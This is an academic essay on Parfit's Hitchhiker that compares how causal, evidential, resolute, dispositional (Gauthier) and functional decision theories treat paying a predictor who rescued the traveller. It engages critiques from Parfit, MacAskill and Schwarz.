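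A follower of EDT may accept. Let *x* be the probability of rescue if they sign and *y* the probability if they do not. The expected utility of signing is 999,000*x* − 1,000,000 and that of not signing is 1,000,000*y* − 1,000,000, so they sign if 999*x* is greater than 1,000*y*. If the driver foresaw the lawyer's offer and was 99% accurate about whether the traveller would end up paying, *x* is 0.99 and *y* is 0.01. The bond is then worth $979,010 to a follower of EDT, the same as before the reading, although it no longer affects the driver's decision. But if the driver considered only what the traveller would do without a bond, signing may reveal nothing about that decision. In that case *x* equals *y*, and a follower of EDT declines as well.

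Once in the city, causal and evidential agents both decline even a free bond. They already know that the driver rescued them, so the bond would only make them pay $1,000 that they could otherwise keep.

The night-time offer closely resembles the ordinary Newcomb problem, in which the prediction is fixed but unknown, and the two theories disagree about the offer for the same reason. But a follower of CDT would sign if they had even a slight doubt that the driver had already read them. If they think a driver who has already read them is only 1% likely to have decided on a rescue, signing too late has an expected cost of $10 and signing in time is worth $979,010, so a chance of about 1 in 98,000 that the driver has not yet read them is enough for them to sign.

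Yudkowsky and Soares use binding commitments to distinguish Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion. A follower of CDT would gladly bind themselves to take one box if they could do so before the prediction. They would refuse to bind themselves not to smoke, even before any cancer had spread, because giving up smoking would not improve their chance of survival.

### Planning without a bond

A stranded traveller is unlikely to have a lawyer nearby who could draw up a binding agreement to pay. Andreou makes a similar point about everyday procrastinators in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*. Someone who never binds themselves to a goal may still care about it, because suitable ways of binding oneself can be hard to find, and people can put off looking for them.

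Without a bond, the traveller can still plan around how they will act later, which decision theorists call *sophisticated choice*. A sophisticated traveller expects to refuse to pay in town and so rejects any plan that depends on their paying. Hieronymi similarly advises Procrastinate to decline the invitation to write a review if he cannot find a way to make himself write it. Declining lets someone else write the review. The traveller has no such alternative, so if they cannot find a bond, they can only foresee that the driver will leave.

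White (2020), in *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning*, argues that people may use predictions about themselves in this way, within limits. In an example of his that Hieronymi discusses, Pierre expects to leak a friend's secret eventually, so he tells it now to impress a popular crowd. White objects that Pierre is treating his own disloyalty as an opportunity. A traveller would be doing the same if they reasoned that they were going to cheat the driver anyway and might as well steal the car, but not if they bought a bond because they expected to refuse to pay.

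The alternative is *resolute choice*, which Edward McClennen defended in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute person carries out an earlier plan because it was the best plan, although nothing enforces it and another act now looks better. A resolute traveller resolves in the desert to pay, and then pays in town. The driver can foresee this and rescues them. Parfit's reply doesn't apply to this traveller, because they know that they will pay and they are sometimes self-denying.

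Andreou argues that if resoluteness is rational, paying to bind oneself may be needlessly roundabout. Rational people could make a plan and follow it, and only people who irrationally lacked resolve would need to bind themselves. Following a plan without paying to be bound would save the traveller up to $979,010.

It is harder to settle whether resoluteness *is* rational. One argument Andreou examines is that it can be rational not to reopen a question one has already decided. This is plausible for a dieter who has sworn off cake. Their preference for cake is temporary, they may reason badly while it lasts, and tomorrow they will probably be glad they resisted. The traveller, however, prefers a free rescue to a paid one, and a paid one to being stranded, both in the desert and in the city. They can think clearly at the cash machine, and tomorrow they would still rather have the $1,000. So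 an argument based on temptation gives them little reason to pay.

Resolute choice also requires the traveller to have had a chance to form a plan. Suppose the driver finds the traveller asleep, predicts from the traveller's diary that they would pay, and drives them to the city before they wake. The traveller has made no plan to pay, so resolute choice gives them no reason to hand over the money. To explain why they should pay, one would have to appeal to what they *would* have resolved if asked.

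### Wanting to be bound, then wanting to be free

A traveller who follows either theory would spend a fortune in the desert to make sure they paid. But if they were under a bond to pay, they would give a corrupt lawyer up to $1,000 to cancel it once they reached the city.

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the causal decision theorists Simon Burgess, in a 2004 paper, and James Joyce, in a 2015 conversation, accept this kind of inconsistency over time as rational. The case for their view is that the traveller's aims stay the same while the options change. Binding themselves to pay can turn a probable death into a probable rescue while they are in the desert, but once they reach the city, the rescue is over and only the $1,000 is at stake. If each choice is best when the traveller makes it, there may be nothing wrong with making both.

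Yudkowsky and Soares object that such a theory is unstable. A follower of CDT who expected to meet drivers and predictors would have reason, by CDT's own standard, to stop following it in those future cases, but would keep following it in any case where the prediction was already fixed. They count it in CDT's favor that applying the theory reveals its flaw, but they doubt that the correct theory of rational choice would give people reason to abandon it as soon as they could. They add that binding oneself takes foresight and can be expensive.

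A defender of CDT can reply that having a reason to abandon a theory does not make the theory false. If a billionaire paid people to believe that the Earth was flat, it might be worth hiring a hypnotist, but the Earth would still be round. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that choice differs from belief because the point of choosing is to get what one values, and people who follow CDT predictably get less of it. The defender can answer that the traveller at the cash machine also wants to get what they value, and will have $1,000 more if they refuse to pay.

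## Whether to judge the act or the disposition behind it

CDT and EDT both assess the traveller's payment separately from the disposition behind it. David Gauthier, who defended drinking the toxin, instead held that a rational act is one that comes from a disposition worth having.

### Gauthier's argument

Applied to the desert, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Being disposed to pay is the best disposition for the traveller to have.
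2. An act is rational if it expresses the best disposition to have.
3. So paying is rational.

Gauthier developed this view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) to show that it is rational to keep mutually beneficial agreements. He conceded that keeping a promise can be worse for the person who keeps it. But he thought people were "translucent", meaning that others can often tell what they intend, so those who mean to cheat lose the chance to make agreements.

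The first premise is easy to accept in the desert case. With a driver who is 99% accurate, the expected payoff is −10,990 for a payer and −990,000 for a refuser. Even the Self-interest Theory implies that the traveller should become a payer if they can. It differs from Gauthier's view only on whether paying is rational for someone who has become a payer, so the dispute is about the second premise.

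In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Parfit argues that it can be rational to give oneself a disposition but irrational to act on it. He calls this "rational irrationality".

### The robber and the drug

Parfit adapted his first counterexample from the economist Thomas Schelling, and in *Reasons and Persons* he calls it Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery. A robber threatens to kill a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. Opening it may not save them, because the robber might kill the whole family to avoid being caught. So the man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a while. The robber sees that threats no longer work on the man and that he is in no state to call the police, so the robber will probably leave. While the drug lasts, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

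Taking the drug was rational, but burning the manuscripts seems about as irrational as an act can be. Premise 2 implies that burning them is rational, since the act expresses the best disposition for the man to have at that moment.

Gauthier replies that the crazy acts do some good, because they convince the robber. Parfit changes the story so that the robber watches the man swallow the drug and already knows what it does. The burning now achieves nothing, but premise 2 still implies that it is rational. Gauthier also replies that "rationality" is a technical term in this debate, so it doesn't matter if his verdict sounds odd. Parfit answers that he was asking what is rational in the ordinary sense, and that Gauthier's conclusion would be trivial if Gauthier had just given the word a new meaning.

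Burning manuscripts is an accidental effect of the drug, whereas payment is what the driver wants. Gauthier might therefore limit premise 2 to acts that a good policy requires. He argued about nuclear deterrence that if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliation, the retaliation itself cannot be irrational. Parfit replies that such policies work through the intention or disposition alone. The traveller gets home because they are someone who will pay, and the payment comes too late to help. Parfit is right about what the payment causes, but if the driver is never wrong, nobody gets the ride without later paying, so the payment is hardly an accidental effect.

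### The bomb and the coconut

Parfit's other counterexample takes place on a desert island with two transparent inhabitants. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb, hoping to enslave the other. The other becomes someone who ignores threats, which is the only way to stay free. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Should the threat-ignorer refuse and die?

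Gauthier at first said yes, then revised his view. Parfit considers three versions of the view, which differ in what they imply about the island and the desert.

| It is rational to act on a disposition if… | Does this support refusing the coconut? | Does this support paying the driver? |
|---|---|---|
| one acquired it because one reasonably expected it to improve one's life | Yes | Yes |
| one has reason to believe that acquiring it has made one's life better overall | Only if it brought greater benefits earlier | Yes, because it saved the traveller's life |
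| one has reason to believe that having it is making one's life better now | No | Not once it has done its work |

The expected-benefit and overall-benefit versions conflict if the traveller learns in town that this driver rescues everyone. Becoming a payer was a sensible precaution, but it gained the traveller nothing and will now cost $1,000. Only the expected-benefit version still supports paying.

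Gauthier adopted the version about overall benefit to handle the coconut case, since a disposition that is about to get someone killed has usually not improved their life. Parfit responds with a case in which ignoring threats had saved the person's life some time before. Gauthier's revised view then implies that they should let themselves be blown up because of a benefit they have already received. Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed, so handing over the coconut would soon lead to freedom. Gauthier would have to agree that it is now rational to try to lose the disposition. Parfit asks how it can be rational to act on a disposition that it is irrational to keep.

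The rescued traveller is in much the same position, but has less to lose. Being disposed to pay saved their life, but it won't benefit them any further and is about to cost them $1,000. Parfit allows that loyalty to a past commitment has some appeal when the commitment is a promise, but little when it is a policy of ignoring threats. This suggests that the appeal comes from the promise and not from the benefits of the disposition.

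The version about present benefit lets the islander live, but it no longer supports paying the driver. Being trustworthy helps the traveller while the driver is deciding whether to rescue them. At the cash machine, the traveller would do better to be untrustworthy just long enough to walk away, unless they are already bargaining for another ride with someone who can read their face. Gauthier wanted to show that keeping such promises is rational in general, which this version doesn't do.

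Gauthier might say that trustworthy people cannot stop being trustworthy for five minutes. Parfit replies that being unable to act differently doesn't make an act rational. An islander who could not bring himself to hand over the coconut would still be dying for no good reason.

Gauthier pointed out that a person disposed to ignore threats may reasonably believe that any exception, even one for cases where ignoring a threat would be disastrous, would make the disposition less useful in advance. The traveller's equivalent would be a disposition to pay unless already safe, which the driver would recognise as a disposition not to pay.

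### The argument from success

A simpler argument for paying is that payers usually live and refusers usually die. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it would be strange to hide decision theory textbooks from loved ones for fear that they would learn the correct theory and do worse because of it.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper answered the similar argument for taking one box in Newcomb's problem by saying that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and rewards people they expect to be irrational, irrational people will get rich. David Lewis endorses this reply in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, but prefers to call the irrational choice "pre-rewarded", because the reward comes first and the choice does not cause it.

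Wells supports the reply with a case in which an observer puts the million in the opaque box for people with blue eyes. If blue-eyed people tend to take one box and green-eyed people tend to take both, those who take one box will be much richer, but only because of their eyes. Wells concludes that results are a fair test of choices only when the people choosing have equal opportunities. Payers and refusers don't have equal opportunities, because the driver usually offers a ride only to payers.

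Yudkowsky and Soares would object that eye colour has nothing to do with what a person chooses, whereas the driver responds to what the traveller will do, whichever theory leads them to do it. A driver who abandoned people simply for believing CDT would be unfair, but this one isn't. This is a good answer to the charge of unfairness, but it doesn't answer Gibbard and Harper's point that a person already in town can no longer affect whether the driver rescues them.

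Sjölander proposes measuring a decision theory's performance by imposing it on a whole population. A rule of paying would do well by this measure if people adopted it before meeting the driver. But followers of CDT already agree that it would be good to become a payer before the meeting.

Gibbard and Harper's reply is more awkward for followers of EDT, many of whom use the success argument to defend taking one box. Lewis thought they could use it consistently. If a person expects a predictor to have richly rewarded only one of their options, EDT counts that option as rational. So a predictor can reward a choice that EDT counts as irrational only if the person doesn't expect the reward.

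Lewis's argument depends on what people believe when they choose. A traveller in town already knows they were rescued, so neither paying nor refusing gives them further evidence about it. Paying is therefore irrational by EDT's standard, yet the driver rescues people who will pay. Evidentialists who think the traveller should refuse therefore need Gibbard and Harper's reply.

They can accept it and still defend taking one box if they compare only people who have the same evidence when choosing. Among people looking at a closed box, those who take one box do better on average, and among people who know they are in town, those who refuse to pay do better by $1,000. But a causalist can object that comparing average returns this way assumes EDT. Wells makes this objection to a similar version of the argument.

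Wells also uses the success argument against EDT, with a game in which everyone has the same opportunities. A fair coin decides whether a box holds a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. Players can take the box for free, which gains them $1,000 on average, or pay $3,000 for the same box. Before choosing, they can look at a light or pay $2,000 not to look.

The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the predictor expects the player to take the box for free. It is off if the box holds the bill and the predictor expects the player to pay for the box. Otherwise, a second coin toss determines whether the light is on.

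Suppose the predictor is never wrong. If the light is on, an evidentialist expects to gain $3,000 by paying for the box and about $2,667 by taking it for free. If the light is off, they expect to lose about $3,667 by paying and $4,000 by taking it for free. So they would pay for the box either way. Because they foresee this, they spend $2,000 to avoid looking at the light, then take the box for free, and lose $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average. Here the evidentialist can't attribute the difference to unequal opportunities.

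### How functional decision theory pays

Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT), according to which one should choose as if setting the output of one's decision procedure wherever it is run or predicted. Levinstein and Soares (2020) also defend FDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work properly, they give the same answer to 6,288 + 1,048, so it would be odd to imagine one answer changing without the other. The driver's prediction is like the second calculator's answer, because the driver has worked out what the traveller's decision procedure will produce in town. A traveller who follows FDT reasons that if that procedure produced "pay", the driver would probably have predicted it and rescued them, and if it produced "refuse", the driver would probably have left them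 behind.

On seeing that they have reached town, an agent who follows CDT or EDT discards every possibility in which they are still in the desert. An agent who follows FDT uses the observation only to identify that they are choosing their response to being in town, and keeps the possibility of being left behind in the calculation.

Yudkowsky and Soares do the calculation for the transparent Newcomb problem, with a predictor who is 99% accurate. If *q* is the probability that the chooser takes both boxes on seeing the second one empty, the expected values of the two responses to seeing both boxes full are:

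Leave the $1,000: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000*q* = $990,000 + $10*q*

Take both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000*q* = $10,010 + $990*q*

(The paper misprints $10,010 as "$110,00".) Taking both is never worth more than $11,000, so a follower of FDT leaves the $1,000 even when they can see the million. If *q* is 1, subtracting $1,001,000 from the values of leaving the $1,000 and taking both gives the desert figures for payers and refusers, −10,990 and −990,000. A follower of FDT still acts on those figures at the cash machine, so they pay without a bond.

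They would refuse to pay a driver so trusting that nearly all refusers get a ride too, because being a payer would then improve their chance of a ride too little to justify the payment.

Unlike Gauthier's view, FDT compares the possible outputs of a decision procedure directly, so it doesn't matter how the traveller came to be a payer or whether being one is still useful. FDT also avoids Parfit's objection about the drug. The robber leaves because he saw the man take the drug, not because he predicted what the man would decide, so FDT gives no reason to burn the manuscripts.

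The coconut is a harder case for FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a blackmailer who demands $1,000 and will cause $1,000,000 of damage if the victim refuses. The blackmailer makes the threat only after predicting that the victim will pay. If the blackmailer wrongly threatens 0.09% of the people who would refuse, refusers lose $900 on average and payers lose $1,000. A follower of FDT therefore refuses even after receiving the threat, when refusing will certainly cost $1,000,000. For the same reason, they might refuse to hand over the coconut if lapses like the bomber's were rare enough.

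Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, from his 2010 paper *Binding and Its Consequences*, also supports paying. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, summarise it as following the plan you would have chosen to be bound by when your life began, before anyone had made any predictions. You would have wanted to bind yourself to pay drivers like this one, so you should pay. Unlike resolute choice, cohesive decision theory doesn't require you to have actually made a plan, so it also applies to a traveller who slept through the rescue. Its reason for paying is that paying fits a hypothetical earlier plan, whereas FDT's reason is that the driver's prediction depends on what your decision procedure produces.

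### Accepting a known loss

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), calls some of FDT's recommendations "insane". He thinks you should obviously pay a blackmailer $1 if doing so saves you from ruin and you will never be in such a situation again. His reason is that you are already being blackmailed, even if people who refuse to pay are rarely blackmailed. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

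MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, turns this into a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, which is that when you are certain what each option will give you, you should choose the one that gives you the most. His example is a choice between two boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now dead, put the bomb there after predicting that you would take the right box. The predictor's error rate is one in a trillion trillion.

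If the predictor considered what you would do on seeing the bomb, FDT recommends taking the left box and burning to death. People disposed to take the left box almost never find a bomb in it, and they save $100. This policy is better when judged in advance, unless burning to death is more than a trillion trillion times as bad as losing $100.

Paying the driver violates Guaranteed Payoffs too, since the rescued traveller knows that refusing is worth 0 and paying −1,000. Anyone who thinks it is rational for a selfish traveller to pay has therefore rejected the principle. The bomb case is a harder test of their view because the agent suffers a horrible death instead of losing $1,000.

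One defence of FDT is that it should be judged by the probabilities a person had before making any observations. MacAskill replies that someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since discovered that they prefer hummus, shouldn't order avocado because of what they used to believe. A commenter on his essay points out that the best policy, even in advance, was to order whichever sandwich they turned out to like. Learning about sandwiches is harmless because the person's choice doesn't affect what they learn, whereas whether the traveller ends up in town depends on what they would do there.

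*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) suggests a compromise in which decision theory determines which choices are rational, and FDT is a theory of how to commit oneself to choices that may be irrational. A traveller could commit early in life to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to. They would then pay the driver while agreeing that the payment was irrational.

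This is close to Parfit's rational irrationality. MacAskill similarly suggests using CDT to judge acts and characters separately, so that refusing to pay is the right act but a payer is the right sort of person to be. Both proposals explain why it is good to be a payer, but neither shows that paying is rational.

Schwarz also doubts that followers of FDT do better overall. In one of his examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT, so if FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not exist. He prefers a miserable life to none, so FDT recommends having children, and he ends up worse off than a childless follower of CDT. A defender could reply that this comparison leaves out the people who were never born, much as comparing travellers in town leaves out those who died in the desert. But it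 is far from obvious that never being born is a loss to anyone, whereas dying in the desert clearly is.

### Supposing an impossible output

FDT also has a technical problem, because it requires supposing something mathematically impossible. A decision procedure that always gives the same output for the same input can no more give a different one than 6,288 + 1,048 can equal 7,000. If the traveller's procedure in fact produces "pay", asking what would have happened if it had produced "refuse" means supposing a contradiction. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so, as Schwarz observes, we could conclude both that the driver would have left the traveller behind and that the driver would have rescued them.

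Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions and call this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. They reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved claims that may turn out to be impossible.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* argues that the problem affects every theory of choice, since anyone who decides by a fixed procedure has to consider options that the procedure will not select. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) disagrees, arguing that CDT holds fixed which things depend causally on the act, but does not hold fixed the initial conditions of the world. A follower of CDT therefore never has to imagine performing one act when those conditions determined another.

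Although he favours CDT, Kocurek thinks that FDT can usually avoid impossible suppositions (*Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, 2024). Most people don't know exactly what procedure they use to make decisions, so they can ask what would happen if their procedure, *whatever it is*, told them to refuse. This supposition is possible because they might have had a different procedure. The difficulty returns for someone who is certain which procedure they use and holds it fixed while imagining a different output. Kocurek thinks FDT can handle this case too, by treating the impossible supposition as a change in what its terms mean, though he doesn't offer a complete theory.

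It can also be unclear whether a prediction depends on someone's decision procedure. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both. This predictor isn't modelling anyone's reasoning, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes, as CDT does. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) tries to avoid such questions by replacing an abstract definition of when two procedures are the same with a more practical test.

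Whether a follower of FDT pays depends on how the driver makes the prediction. If the traveller has worked out what they will do in town and their face shows it, the prediction plausibly depends on the traveller's decision procedure, and a follower of FDT pays. But if the driver simply knows that people from the traveller's village usually pay, the prediction would have been the same whatever this traveller's procedure produced. A follower of FDT would then keep the money, even if that driver's predictions were just as accurate.
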